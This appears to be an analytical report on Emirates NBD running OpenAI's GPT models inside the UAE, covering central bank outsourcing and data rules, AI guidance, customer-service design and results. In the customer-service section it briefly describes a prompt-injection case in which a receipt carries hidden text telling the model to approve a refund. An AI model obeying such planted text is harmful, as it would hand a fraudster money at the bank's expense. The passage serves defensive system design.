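#### GPT models through Microsoft

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, which has a region in Dubai called UAE North. In February 2024, a Microsoft employee wrote in *AzureOpenAI not available in UAE North Region* (navba-MSFT, 2024) that the region supported OpenAI's models but that access was extremely limited and customers couldn't yet apply for it.

Azure may process prompts elsewhere even when a model is available in its UAE North region. In June 2026 Microsoft offered many GPT models in UAE North, up to GPT-5.4, in a "Global" form, which may send prompts to any Azure region that has the model. For customers who pay by the token and want processing to stay in UAE North, it offered only three embedding models and Whisper, which turns speech into text. Microsoft announced GPT-5.6 on Azure in Global form and for multi-country data zones, with no UAE-only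 version.

Customers can also reserve a fixed amount of computing capacity in one region. Ramakrishnan (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Request for Confirmation on Data Residency for Azure OpenAI PTUs*, whether reserved capacity in UAE North would keep all processing in the country, citing central bank rules. The reply was that inference "is designed to occur within the UAE North datacenter", but that monitoring might send metadata and parts of prompts abroad.

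This suggests that a UAE bank could have run GPT models in the country eleven months before the Emirates NBD announcement. The evidence isn't strong. The reply isn't a contract term, and it came from an anonymous account that didn't specify which GPT models were available. Ramakrishnan didn't name an employer, so the question may not have come from a bank. Still, somebody with duties under the central bank's rules was seriously considering this route in 2025.

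UAE banks may have had other ways to use GPT models inside the country. Microsoft had announced that its office assistant Copilot, which uses GPT models, would process data in the UAE from early 2026. If that service started on time, any UAE bank with Copilot might have had a GPT model working on its documents locally. A bank could also have installed gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight GPT models that OpenAI released in August 2025, though they are weaker than OpenAI's commercial models.

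#### Other banks and other models

First Abu Dhabi Bank also has advanced AI. The National's *Emirates NBD and FAB lead responsible AI index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the research firm Evident ranked Emirates NBD first among banks in the Middle East and Africa for AI adoption, and First Abu Dhabi Bank third. Evident found evidence that First Abu Dhabi Bank was using agents in payment processing, relationship management and software development. The article doesn't specify which models these agents use or where they run, so it's unclear whether they contradict the claim that Emirates NBD is the first bank to run GPT models inside the UAE.

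A bank can also run other companies' models locally. Telnyx's *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live* advertises Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model hosted on hardware in Dubai, to banks and other customers, but names no bank that uses it. The October announcement covers only OpenAI's models, so a local Kimi service wouldn't contradict it. For the same reason, the announcement doesn't establish that Emirates NBD is the first bank in the region to run a large language model of any kind in its own country.

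A bank that reserved Azure capacity or installed an open-weight model did not have to disclose it and might well prefer not to, so the lack of a known earlier bank is weak evidence that Emirates NBD is the first. It appears to be the first MENA bank to announce that it will use OpenAI's own UAE inference service. Neither Emirates NBD nor OpenAI has published evidence for a broader claim.

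## What UAE banking rules require for customer data and outside suppliers

UAE banks may use an AI service that runs abroad, but the conditions are hard to meet. Before a bank shares identifiable customer data outside the country, it needs approval from the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) and written consent from the customer. Running the model in the UAE removes those conditions, but only for data that actually stays in the country. Most of the bank's other duties apply wherever the supplier's computers are.

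### The 2021 outsourcing rules

The main requirements are in the Central Bank of the UAE's *Outsourcing Regulation for Banks* (2021). The CBUAE issued binding standards along with it and gave banks until the end of 2023 to bring older contracts into line. Much depends on how it defines these terms:

- Outsourcing is an agreement with another party, inside or outside the UAE, to perform continuously an activity that the bank does or could do itself.
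- A material business activity is one whose disruption could significantly affect the bank's operations or its ability to manage risks.
- Confidential Data is account or other data about a customer whom the recipient could identify, either from the data alone or by combining it with other information that the recipient has or is likely to get.
- The Master System of Record is all the data, including Confidential Data, that a bank needs for its core activities. These include serving clients, managing risks and complying with the law.

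OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.5, so Emirates NBD couldn't run the model itself. Using it still looks like outsourcing rather than just buying a tool, because the activities in question are answering customers and reading files, which the bank already does. Martin Hayward, a lawyer at Al Tamimi, also reads the definition of outsourcing broadly, as covering everything from payroll to IT.

Confidential Data includes data about companies that are bank customers, so the ownership papers in the compliance officer's PDF would count even if they contained no passports.

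### The central bank's non-objection

A bank must obtain a "notice of non-objection" from the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) before it outsources a material activity. The bank assesses which activities are material, under a policy that its board approves. The CBUAE's *Outsourcing Standards for Banks* (2021) require it to consider at least the effect on its risk control, performance and legal compliance, the consequences if the supplier fails, and the nature of the data it shares.

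Whether Emirates NBD's use of the models is material probably depends on the task. A tool that helps employees reword their emails is unlikely to be material. A service that answers customers from their account records might well be, because an outage would affect customers directly and the prompts would contain a lot of Confidential Data.

Before it signs the contract, the bank must ask the CBUAE for a non-objection. It must send summaries of its risk assessment and its checks on the supplier, with evidence that the board or a board committee approved the plan. It must also confirm that its internal audit and compliance functions agree.

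The CBUAE says it will generally not let banks outsource core banking activities or key control functions, such as risk management and compliance. Emirates NBD plans to use GPT models in both. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rule, because a bank still runs its own compliance function if its employees decide each case with the help of a model's summary. That would be harder to argue if the model made the decisions.

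The October announcement doesn't mention a non-objection. The bank may still have one, since the regulation doesn't require the bank or the CBUAE to publish it. The bank may instead have judged its first uses immaterial, in which case it didn't need one.

### Contract terms and the right to inspect

The CBUAE also prescribes much of what a bank's contract with a supplier must contain. For a contract with OpenAI, the most relevant terms are these:

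- The bank and its customers keep ownership of their data, and the bank has unrestricted access to its data, including when the contract ends.
- The contract covers how OpenAI destroys the data afterwards.
- Neither OpenAI nor its subcontractors may give anyone else access to Confidential Data without specific authorisation from the bank or the customer.
- The contract specifies how far OpenAI may use subcontractors, and on what conditions.
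- OpenAI tells the bank about any breach of its data without undue delay.
- The CBUAE can demand information directly from OpenAI and visit its premises.

The inspection right is probably the hardest of these for a supplier to accept. The CBUAE normally gets its information from the bank, but it wants the same access to outsourced work as to work the bank does itself. On a visit, its inspectors could ask for data and question OpenAI's staff. OpenAI is unlikely to offer this access to every business customer, so Emirates NBD may have needed a special clause. *New Outsourcing Regulation for Banks Operating within the UAE* (2021), a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, pointed out that mandatory terms make some matters non-negotiable.

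Inspectors might not find much, though, because OpenAI keeps few prompts and answers under Zero Data Retention. The bank would have to keep its own records to show the CBUAE what a model had done.

The bank must also make sure every subcontractor handling Confidential Data follows the rules. These subcontractors could include Cloudflare and the undisclosed operator of the UAE data centre, whose identity the bank would have to know.

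### Article 6, clause by clause

Article 6 of the regulation covers outsourcing outside the UAE. The table's middle column summarises the binding text. The last column is an interpretation that assumes storage and inference both stay in the UAE.

| Clause | Rule | Effect of local storage and inference |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | The bank keeps its Master System of Record in the UAE at all times | Local storage helps; local inference makes no difference |
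| 6.2 | With CBUAE approval, a foreign bank's branch may instead keep a copy in the UAE and update it at least daily | None, as Emirates NBD is a UAE bank |
| 6.3 | The bank needs CBUAE approval and the customer's written consent and acknowledgement to share Confidential Data abroad | The duty falls away for data that stays in the UAE |
| 6.4 | The bank may not share Confidential Data with a supplier domiciled in a country with weaker protection | Unclear, as OpenAI is American |
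| 6.5 | A contract with a party abroad must preserve data ownership and CBUAE access | The duty remains if the OpenAI company that signs is abroad |
| 6.6 | The bank may not agree to store data where secrecy or other laws limit supervisors' access | Local storage avoids the problem |
| 6.7, 6.8 | The bank considers political, economic, legal, operational and reputational risks of a supplier abroad | Less risk from the location of the computers; the risks from a foreign company remain |
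| 6.9 | The bank complies with data protection law before it signs with a supplier abroad | The duty remains |
| 6.10, 6.11 | The bank has policies, security requirements and staff training for sharing Confidential Data abroad | Not needed if it shares none |
| 6.12 | Subcontractors follow the same rules on sharing abroad | The bank still has to check them |
| 6.13 | Third parties maintain adequate security and service | The duty remains |
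| 6.14 | The CBUAE may work through foreign authorities to supervise suppliers abroad | Less necessary for the computers, but perhaps still necessary for staff and records |

Clause 6.1 would not by itself stop a bank from sending a copy of a loan file to a model in Europe, because the original would still be in the UAE. The clause matters more for the model's output. If the compliance officer relies on a model's summary when she approves an account, the bank may later need that summary to prove it followed the rules. The summary would then be part of the Master System of Record. If it exists only in her ChatGPT history, that history has to be stored in the UAE.

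Under the regulation, a UAE bank "must" keep the whole record in the country, and the only exception is for branches of foreign banks. In a guide for the legal directory Chambers, lawyers at the firm GLA & Co describe this requirement less strictly. They write that they deliberately softened their account of it in favour of a model based on permissions and controls, but the regulation's wording does not support that reading.

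#### Consent to share data abroad

Clause 6.3 best explains the demand for local inference. If the models ran in Europe, Emirates NBD would need the CBUAE's approval and then written consent from each customer whose data might appear in a prompt. Each customer would also have to acknowledge in writing that someone might get access to the data through legal proceedings abroad.

A customer might ask why a transfer to her brother, who also banks with Emirates NBD, hasn't arrived. The transfer record relates to both of them. If she has consented and he hasn't, the bank's software would have to remove his details before sending the prompt abroad. The software would need to check every request for details of customers who hadn't consented, and the bank would need another way to serve those who refused. Consent might be manageable for a few hundred corporate clients, but hardly for a service in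 an app with millions of users.

The CBUAE left open how the approval process would work and what form of consent would be enough, two questions Simmons & Simmons raised in 2021. The firm argued for express consent, because banks could otherwise bury the permission in long terms of use.

If the bank runs the models in the UAE, it doesn't need to get the special consent and acknowledgement, but the risk that the acknowledgement describes may remain. A foreign court might still try to order an American company to produce data it holds in the UAE.

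#### OpenAI's domicile

Clause 6.4 requires the bank to consider where the supplier is domiciled, which doesn't change when the supplier installs GPUs in the UAE. Read literally, the clause requires Emirates NBD to satisfy itself that the United States, or wherever the contracting OpenAI company is domiciled, protects Confidential Data as well as the UAE does. But the clause defines the required protection as what would apply "if the data was kept in the UAE", which suggests the CBUAE was thinking of data that leaves the country. If so, the clause would have little relevance to a fully local service.

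The regulation also doesn't specify who judges whether a country's protection is good enough. Simmons & Simmons expected the regulator to draw up a list of acceptable countries. Without such a list, a bank has to make the comparison itself and risk the CBUAE disagreeing.

### Duties that local inference doesn't remove

The bank must enter its agreement with OpenAI in a register of all its outsourcing, material or not. It must record what the service does, whether it involves Confidential Data and whether the bank considers it material. The CBUAE can ask for the register at any time.

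The bank's internal auditors must cover the outsourced work as if the bank did it itself. Large technology suppliers often give customers a ready-made report from an outside auditor, but this may not be enough. Under the CBUAE's standards, the bank's auditors must be able to demand a wider audit where necessary, for example if the report left out the UAE region.

OpenAI would have to tell the bank about a data breach. The bank would then have to tell the CBUAE immediately if the incident materially breached the contract or was likely to have a significant impact on the bank. The 2025 central bank law would also require the bank to notify affected customers promptly. These requirements would be the same whether the breach happened in a data centre in Dubai or in Virginia.

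Running the models in the UAE makes several of these duties easier to carry out. Inspectors could visit the data centre without help from a foreign regulator, and the bank would have fewer countries to cover in its risk assessment.

### Hard cases

The following cases all depend on the rule about sharing data abroad, but the regulation doesn't define "shared". Only the CBUAE can settle them authoritatively, because its Regulatory Development Division officially interprets the regulation.

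#### Text extraction on a computer abroad

OpenAI's standard terms allow ChatGPT to extract the text of the compliance officer's PDF outside the UAE. If it does, a customer's Confidential Data leaves the country.

Clause 6.3 has no exception for brief or automatic processing. If it did, a bank could run the entire model in Europe without asking its customers, as long as the supplier stored nothing there, and local inference would be legally unnecessary. This counts against the defence that the bank gave the file to OpenAI in the UAE and OpenAI then used another of its own computers abroad, where nobody reads the text and OpenAI keeps it only temporarily.

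The stricter reading is therefore more convincing. It also fits the Chambers guide, which advises banks to get both CBUAE clearance and customer consent when they must process confidential data outside the UAE.

#### An engineer who looks at data from abroad

If an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco opens a failed request to find out what went wrong, the stored file stays in the UAE but its contents appear on the engineer's screen. This is closer to the everyday meaning of sharing than automatic text extraction is, because a person abroad learns something about the customer. A bank would therefore be unwise to rely on the file having stayed in the UAE.

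The bank must also protect its data from unauthorised access by a supplier's staff, so even an engineer in Dubai would cause a problem by opening the request without permission. The bank could ask OpenAI to use support staff in the UAE, require approval for each access, or remove customers' details before reporting a fault.

#### Anonymised prompts

A bank might replace a customer's name and account number with a code before it sends a prompt. The prompt is still Confidential Data if the recipient could identify the customer from it, alone or combined with other information the recipient has or is likely to get. If only the bank can connect the code to the customer, and nothing else in the prompt reveals who it is, the data falls outside the definition, and the bank could send it to a newer model abroad without the customer's consent.

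That works well for the failed card payment, where the model needs only the fact that a customer reached a spending limit, but badly for a loan file. "A family company that owns three hotels in Fujairah and sold a fourth in May" contains no name, but anyone with a search engine might identify the company. The code can also fail if an employee uses it in one ChatGPT conversation and types the customer's real name next to it in another, because OpenAI would then have both the coded details and the name they belong to.

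After removing names, the bank would therefore still have to test whether someone with access to the rest of its OpenAI account and to public information could identify the customer.

#### Customers of the bank's foreign businesses

If Emirates NBD's Egyptian business used the UAE models, its customers' data would leave Egypt, and Egyptian law would determine whether the bank may send it. The same applies to Saudi and Indian customers under their own countries' laws. The CBUAE's approval can't replace permission that another country requires.

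The UAE's Outsourcing Regulation is also awkward to apply here, because the CBUAE requires UAE banks to follow it across their whole group, including subsidiaries and foreign branches. Read literally, the regulation would require the bank to get the Egyptian customer's written consent before sending the model's answer back to Cairo, because the answer contains Confidential Data and leaves the UAE. It would also require the bank to keep every foreign subsidiary's master records in the UAE. The CBUAE is very unlikely to have intended either result.

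The definition of "bank" covers only institutions licensed under UAE central bank law, so the customers of a subsidiary that is a separate Egyptian company are arguably not customers of a "bank". This argument is weaker for a foreign branch, which is legally part of the UAE bank. If the Dubai head office ran an AI tool for a subsidiary, the bank would still have to include that service when it assesses outsourcing risk across the group.

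### The 2025 central bank law and the data protection law

The CBUAE wrote its outsourcing rules under a 2018 law, which was replaced in September 2025. Article 147 of the new law, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (6) of 2025 Regarding the Central Bank* (2025), makes all data about a bank's customers and their transactions confidential, even after the customers leave the bank. Nobody may let a third party read this data, directly or indirectly, without the customer's consent, apart from some legal exceptions.

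This article doesn't distinguish between third parties in the UAE and abroad. Read strictly, it requires a bank to get the customer's consent before giving account data to any outside supplier, including OpenAI in the UAE. But the law leaves the details to the CBUAE's regulations, and the Outsourcing Regulation specifically requires written consent only for sharing data abroad, so the bank may be able to rely on a more general consent for a local service. Even then, according to the Chambers guide, the CBUAE's consumer protection rules require a clear written explanation before the customer consents and normally let customers withdraw consent at any time.

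If a bank breaks the CBUAE's rules, the CBUAE can fine it up to AED 1 billion (about $272 million) or revoke its licence. A person who intentionally discloses customer data can face prison, a fine of AED 100,000 to 500,000, or both. Under the Outsourcing Regulation, the CBUAE can also order a bank to end a contract that breaks the rules or endangers Confidential Data, so it could make Emirates NBD stop using OpenAI's service.

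OpenAI probably doesn't need a CBUAE licence. Pinsent Masons' *CBUAE updates guidance for technology firms after regulation shift* (2026) reports that the central bank doesn't intend to regulate suppliers whose services to licensed institutions are purely technical. The central bank said this in an FAQ, which isn't legally binding.

The UAE's general data protection law, from 2021, matters less for customer records. It covers UAE organisations that process data about individuals inside or outside the country but excludes banking and credit data that has its own legislation, according to Clifford Chance's *New UAE Data Protection Law* (2021). DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE* also says the law leaves the rules on banking and credit data intact. The exclusion probably doesn't cover everything a bank holds. If an employee uses ChatGPT to draft a colleague's performance review, the review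 is personal data but not banking data, so the general law would presumably apply.

### Whether the 2021 rules have changed

The Outsourcing Regulation appears not to have been amended. *Article 6* (2021), a page in the online rulebook of the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE), still had the original wording in September 2025. Under Article 183 of the 2025 law, existing regulations remain in force until the CBUAE replaces them, and the CBUAE confirmed in its list of questions that it had repealed none.

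The CBUAE has since issued guidance on AI (2026) and a new regulation on operational risk, which replaces one from 2018. According to Crowe's *UAE Central Bank Operational Risk Management Regulation* (2026), banks must still keep the Master System of Record in the UAE when they outsource.

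## GPT models in customer service and staff work

When a bank uses a GPT model to answer customers, the bank's own software has to find the right records and determine what happens to the model's answer. Many of the possible failures occur in those steps. The following invented example shows one common way to build such a service.

### A disputed card payment

A customer writes in the bank's app that she doesn't recognise a payment of AED 640 to "GHT Trading LLC" and wants her money back. A thief may have her card details, but she may have eaten at a restaurant whose owner trades under another name, or her husband may have used his card on her account.

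The bank has to establish who a customer is before the model receives anything. Once she has logged in, the software has her customer number and can attach it to every request for data. A badly built service would let the model take the number from the conversation instead, so anyone could type in a stranger's number and ask about that person's payments.

Next, the software fetches her records. The model can't read the card system directly, so it writes a request in a fixed format, for example to look up payments of AED 640 in the past month, which the bank's software can carry out or refuse. The software should search only this customer's cards and return only the details needed to answer her question, such as the date, the merchant's name and town, and whether someone entered a PIN. Her salary and loan history should stay out of the prompt. Limiting the data this way is much safer than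 letting the model read everything and instructing it to keep other people's data secret, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions but can't reveal records they never received.

Even a correct search can raise a privacy problem. If her husband made the payment, she will learn from the answer where he was that evening. As the main cardholder, she probably sees his payments on her statement anyway, but the bank has to decide in advance how to handle such cases and write the rule into its software.

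When a customer asks about a payment to a company she doesn't recognise, the model may correctly connect the company's registered name with a restaurant, or it may guess. If it guesses wrong and the payment was fraudulent, she may drop a valid claim. The model might also give her another bank's deadline for disputing a payment, because its training material covers many banks. Emirates NBD could reduce that risk by putting its own dispute rules into the prompt.

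Outsiders can also write text that ends up in the prompt. For example, a dishonest customer could upload a receipt with an instruction in tiny print to approve the refund, and the model may treat it as an instruction from the bank. This trick, known as prompt injection, does little harm here if the model cannot approve refunds.

The software can check the draft before the customer sees it. A simple program can compare the amount and date with the card record and block any message that contains a full card number. A second model can compare the draft with the bank's dispute rules. These checks catch wrong figures more reliably than wrong judgements, so the message about the restaurant could still contain a false conclusion even if every figure were right.

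What the software does next should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause:

- It can answer a question about a merchant's name straight away, since the customer can object if the answer makes no sense to her.
- It can act by blocking the card. That stops a thief, but it could also leave a customer abroad unable to pay for her hotel, so the software should ask her first.
- It can hand the case over to an employee, which is the safest choice if the bank may refuse the refund. The employee needs the original conversation and records. If the model wrongly writes in a summary that the customer remembered the restaurant, an employee who sees only the summary can't notice the mistake.

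Staff tools need the same controls, except that the software has to check what the employee is allowed to see. A model with a good search tool makes old mistakes in access rights more serious. If a confidential file has been in a folder open to the whole bank for years, few employees will have come across it, but the model may find it as soon as someone asks a related question.

Running the model in the UAE does not prevent these errors. If the software puts the wrong customer's record into a prompt, the bank has leaked that customer's data even though the data never left the country.

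### The central bank's guidance on AI

The CBUAE's February 2026 guidance note covers many of these problems and applies to every financial institution that the central bank licenses. The CBUAE published the note on 11 February, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, and announced it in a press release on 23 February (CBUAE, 2026).

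The note isn't legally binding, but the law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) expects it to feature in the CBUAE's supervision of banks. The firm adds that the note covers large language models and supplements existing rules, including those on consumer protection, which banks must follow.

The table applies the main principles to the disputed payment. Its middle column combines accounts from Pinsent Masons, Hadef & Partners and Reddy (2026), in *Experts welcome CBUAE’s guidelines on use of AI by financial institutions*.

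| Principle | What the CBUAE expects | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The board and senior managers answer for the choice of model, its use and its results | The board gets reports on wrong answers and complaints |
| Fairness | AI doesn't discriminate against customers or manipulate them | The bank tests the same dispute with different names and languages |
| Disclosure | Customers know when they are dealing with AI, in Arabic and English | The app tells her before she starts typing |
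| Explanation | Customers can learn the logic behind an AI-assisted decision | The bank tells her which records led to a refusal |
| Human review | Customers can challenge a decision and ask a person to review it | An employee looks at the original records again |
| Opting out | The bank considers letting customers refuse AI decisions | She can take the dispute to an employee from the start |
| Data and privacy | The bank uses personal data only for legitimate and proportionate purposes | The prompt contains the payment but not her salary |
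| Suppliers | The bank stays responsible for AI it buys, checks the supplier and can suspend the system | The bank can switch the model off and handle disputes another way |

How strictly the principles apply depends on whether the AI makes a "high-impact decision". The CBUAE defines this as a decision that "materially affects a customer's access to financial products or services", as quoted in Frederik Bisbjerg's commentary on the note's effect on insurers. The CBUAE gives loan applications and insurance claims as examples.

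Explaining who GHT Trading is clearly doesn't meet that definition. Blocking the card arguably does, since the customer can no longer use it. Refusing the refund is harder to classify. She keeps her account and card, so a bank could argue that her access hasn't changed. But a refund claim is much like an insurance claim, which the CBUAE counts, so a cautious bank would treat the refusal as high-impact.

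#### The employee's role

The CBUAE distinguishes three levels of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", the AI recommends and a person decides. With a "human on the loop", the AI handles routine tasks while a person monitors the results and can step in. With a "human out of the loop", nobody is directly involved, and the CBUAE accepts this only for "low-risk, non-material processes" with suitable controls.

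An employee should review any decision to refuse a refund. For questions about merchants' names, employees could probably just read a sample of conversations and watch for complaints. A bank with millions of customers could hardly do more, because having employees approve each answer would save little work compared with having them write it.

#### Explaining a GPT model's decision

The principle of explanation is hard for a bank to meet if it uses GPT models. Reddy reports that institutions must keep documentation on a model's design, training data and assumptions, but OpenAI hasn't published most of this information for its commercial models. Hadef & Partners advise banks to secure enough access to documentation and model logic in their contracts. Mustafa Domanic of the consultancy Oliver Wyman told Reddy that banks will struggle to apply their traditional validation methods to other companies'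 language models.

Even full access to the model wouldn't give the customer a useful explanation of a refusal, because nobody can read the reason from the billions of numbers in the model. The bank could ask the model to explain, but the explanation might be plausible without matching how the model reached its answer.

It would be better not to let the model decide. If the model only collects the records and drafts the letter, while an employee or a fixed rule decides on the refund, the bank can give her the real reason. It might be that someone entered the correct PIN at a terminal in Sharjah an hour after she had used the same card nearby. (She could still challenge that reason, for example if a thief had watched her enter the PIN.)

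#### Testing for bias

Hadef & Partners say banks should test for bias at least once a year and after any material change to a model. OpenAI's UAE model list changes often, so a bank that always moved to the newest model would have to test much more than once a year.

For the disputed payment, the bank could write a few hundred realistic complaints, vary only the customer's name, nationality or language, and compare how often the model recommends a refund or passes the case to an employee. Language may be the largest risk in the UAE, where many customers write in Hindi, Urdu or informal Arabic. If the model misunderstands these customers more often, they get worse service, even though nobody intended it. Domanic also expects banks to have trouble with tools that rely on foreign data, because the UAE's population is varied.

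#### Whether customers can refuse AI

Press and legal accounts differ on customers' ability to opt out of AI decisions. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* says alternative arrangements should be available to customers who don't want an AI decision. Pinsent Masons describe a weaker expectation, that banks should consider an opt-out where appropriate, given the risk to the customer. Al Tamimi's *AI in Insurance* (2026) supports that reading and adds that an institution may consider whether an opt-out is feasible. The lawyers' version is more likely to be right, because both firms describe the condition in detail. Emirates NBD could therefore probably require customers to start with the AI chat, as long as they could get a person to review any important decision.

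### What Emirates NBD had already done with AI

Emirates NBD began a large data analysis programme with the consultancy McKinsey in 2021. McKinsey's *How a UAE bank transformed to lead with AI and advanced analytics* reports that the bank produced more than 100 models and built a core team of more than 70 people in the programme's first two years. Many of these models were probably not language models but predictive ones, which estimate, for example, which customers might want an investment product. The bank aimed to earn back five to seven times what it spent, according to McKinsey, which was describing its own client.

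The bank's first big step into generative AI came in 2023, with Microsoft. Dubai Media Office's *Emirates NBD to transform business operations and enhance productivity with generative AI* describes three parts:

- More than a thousand developers got GitHub Copilot X, an assistant that suggests computer code.
- The bank joined an early trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises text in office programs.
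- The bank said it would use ChatGPT in all business and support functions, including contact centres, marketing, legal, compliance and risk.

The third part overlaps heavily with the October 2026 announcement. OpenAI did not offer local inference in 2023, and the need for customers' consent to send their data abroad may have limited Emirates NBD's use of ChatGPT. The bank still reported in May 2025 that since 2024 it had introduced assistants that help frontline staff during calls and a tool that summarises legal documents.

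Rio-Tinto said on a podcast in May 2026 that 2,300 of the bank's engineers had Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026, *NEW: Top AI banks in the Middle East & Africa*). He called it the biggest deployment of Claude Code in the Middle East. OpenAI will therefore have to compete for the programming work, for which the bank has the least need to run models in the UAE.

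The number of AI systems the bank runs depends on whether it counts uses or models. PR Newswire's *Techstars and Emirates NBD partner to accelerate enterprise-grade AI and FinTech solutions* (2026) reported more than 50 active uses in July, which fits the 65 in production that Hancock reported in November. The 100 models from the McKinsey programme are a separate count, since one use can need several models and a bank retires old ones.

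### The Evident index

The ranking that Emirates NBD topped in June 2026 covers 25 large banks. Evident (2026), the research firm that compiled it, scores each bank on 65 indicators from publicly available data, in four weighted groups:

| Group | Weight | What it covers | Emirates NBD's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 45% | AI staff, hiring and training | 3 |
| Innovation | 25% | Research, patents, investments, partnerships and open-source work | 3 |
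| Leadership | 20% | What the bank and its executives say publicly about AI, including results | 2 |
| Transparency | 10% | Staff, methods and publications on responsible AI | 14 |

Emirates NBD ranked first overall, though it did not lead any single group. It did well in the three groups that carry 90% of the weight. Mousavizadeh and Ayles, who run Evident, report that it had more AI staff in software implementation and product management than any other bank in the ranking. The next three banks finished within a point of one another on a 100-point scale, so small changes in the weights could change the order at the top.

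The index is a reasonable guide to whether a bank has the people to put AI to use, but it doesn't test the systems themselves, such as by measuring how often a chatbot gives customers wrong answers. A bank's results enter the score only if the bank publishes them. Evident's *2026 Key Findings Report* (2026) counted just over 50 documented AI uses at all 25 banks over two years. Almost a quarter of these, about a dozen, were at UAE banks. Emirates NBD alone claims more than 50, so Evident can have seen only a small part of what the bank does.

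The National's headline misleadingly called this a "responsible AI" index. Responsible AI makes up a tenth of the score and was Emirates NBD's weakest group. The bank's statement, in Dubai Media Office's *Emirates NBD ranked #1 in inaugural Evident AI Index for Banks*, praised its performance across all four groups and left out the 14th place. Outsiders have less evidence of Emirates NBD's safeguards than of those at First Abu Dhabi Bank, which came first in that group, but a low rank for transparency doesn't show that Emirates NBD uses AI carelessly.

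### Evidence on results

Most of the published results come from the banks themselves. Emirates NBD's figures don't cover GPT models run in the UAE, but they give some idea of what the bank might gain from such models.

#### Customer service

Emirates NBD's conversational agent lets customers make requests in their own words and handles more than 60 kinds of task. WAM reported in November 2026 that the agent had increased "self-service completion" fivefold, but the significance of this is unclear without the starting level. A fivefold rise could be from 4% to 20% of requests or from 15% to 75%. The bank may instead be counting the number of completed requests, which would rise if more customers used the service.

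If the bank measures completion, it might also record a success when the customer with the disputed payment accepts a false explanation and closes the app. It would learn more by counting how many customers contact it again about the same problem and by having employees check a random sample of answers.

The bank's figures for opening accounts are more informative because they include a starting point. Its document system, which reads and checks customers' papers, raised the share of customers who joined digitally from 25% to 86% and cut the time to open an account from about 45 minutes to 20. But WAM reported no comparison group. If the bank simplified its forms or steered customers away from branches at the same time, those changes would account for part of the improvement.

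The best-known independent study of language models in customer service comes from outside banking. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced a GPT-based assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

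The study is good evidence for tools like Emirates NBD's call assistants, but weaker evidence for a chatbot that answers customers directly, because no employee can reject a bad suggestion. It also used a much older model than those now on OpenAI's UAE list, so newer tools may well help more.

#### Staff productivity

Emirates NBD reported in November that its AI platform makes software delivery up to three times faster, presumably on the best projects, and that about 95% of the platform's users work with it daily. In the spring, AI wrote a little over a quarter of the code that the bank put into service. Even if AI had written that code instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the engineers would have finished their coding only about a third faster. The larger figure must come from help with other work, such as design and testing, from a later rise in AI's share of the code, or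 from a few unusually suitable projects.

Other banks report smaller or narrower gains. Mousavizadeh and Ayles quote two finance chiefs who spoke at a conference in June 2026:

- At BBVA, a Spanish bank, some engineering teams save half the time they used to spend writing and testing code.
- At Barclays, a British bank, AI has sped up the process of getting code into production by 15%.

The two figures are closer than they look. If writing and testing code takes 30% of the time from idea to finished product, halving it shortens the whole process by 15%. The rest goes on meetings, approvals and security checks, which are extensive at a bank. BBVA has worked closely with OpenAI and offers an app inside ChatGPT, but Mousavizadeh and Ayles don't specify which tools produced the saving in programming. The saving is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's products in particular.

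Outside programming, Emirates NBD's most detailed figures concern recruitment. According to Reddy (2026), in *Emirates NBD, FAB among top three in inaugural MEA AI banking index*, the bank reported that more than 98,000 AI-enabled job interviews had saved recruiters 13,000 hours, or about eight minutes per interview, which is modest and believable. The bank also saved about $400,000 by avoiding in-person interviews with candidates who would not have progressed. That is less than 0.01% of its profit for the first nine months of 2026. The bank published no evidence on whether it now hires better or worse people, which matters far more to it than the recruiters' time.

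First Abu Dhabi Bank reports that AI advisers in its commercial business raised revenue per relationship manager by 30%. Revenue also depends on interest rates, the economy and which clients each manager has, so the figure is difficult to interpret without a comparison group.

McKinsey reports that Emirates NBD measured the effect of its earlier analytics projects with synthetic control groups. Analysts build such a group by combining data on customers or branches that didn't get a new tool so that together they resemble those that did, and then compare the two. The bank could run a simpler test of the GPT models by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its contact-centre staff for the first three months. It could then compare how many disputes each half resolved, how many customers called back, and how many decisions a reviewer later overturned.

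## GPT models in risk and compliance work

In several published tests, language models cleared far more innocent customers than older screening software did, but they also cleared some people who should have been flagged. GPT models could therefore save Emirates NBD's compliance staff a lot of reading, but staff would still have to check the cases the models cleared.

### From an odd payment to a report

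Emirates NBD hasn't published its procedures, but banks generally work in the same order. In this invented example, a small company in Sharjah that sells phone parts makes eleven cash deposits in a week and sends most of the money abroad the next day.

1. The bank's monitoring software compares the company's payments with a set of rules. One rule looks for repeated deposits just below the amount that would attract attention on its own, so the software raises an alert.
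2. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a busy holiday season. She either closes the alert with a written reason or passes it on.
3. An investigator reads the company's ownership papers, invoices and earlier alerts, and looks up the people who received the money.
4. If the suspicion remains, the bank reports it to the UAE's Financial Intelligence Unit. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, but it must not let the customer find out about the report.

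Sanctions screening checks names rather than payment patterns. The CBUAE's *Sanctions Screening* requires banks to compare their customers, the owners behind companies and the parties to every transaction with lists of sanctioned people and organisations. It warns that the results depend on the quality of the bank's information. For example, if a customer's record has no date of birth, an analyst will struggle to tell the customer from a sanctioned person with the same name.

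### Language models and scoring models

Banks can sort alerts with a statistical scoring model, which learns from thousands of past alerts with known outcomes. The model uses numbers such as the size, frequency and destination of payments to calculate how likely a new alert is to be real, but it can't read an invoice.

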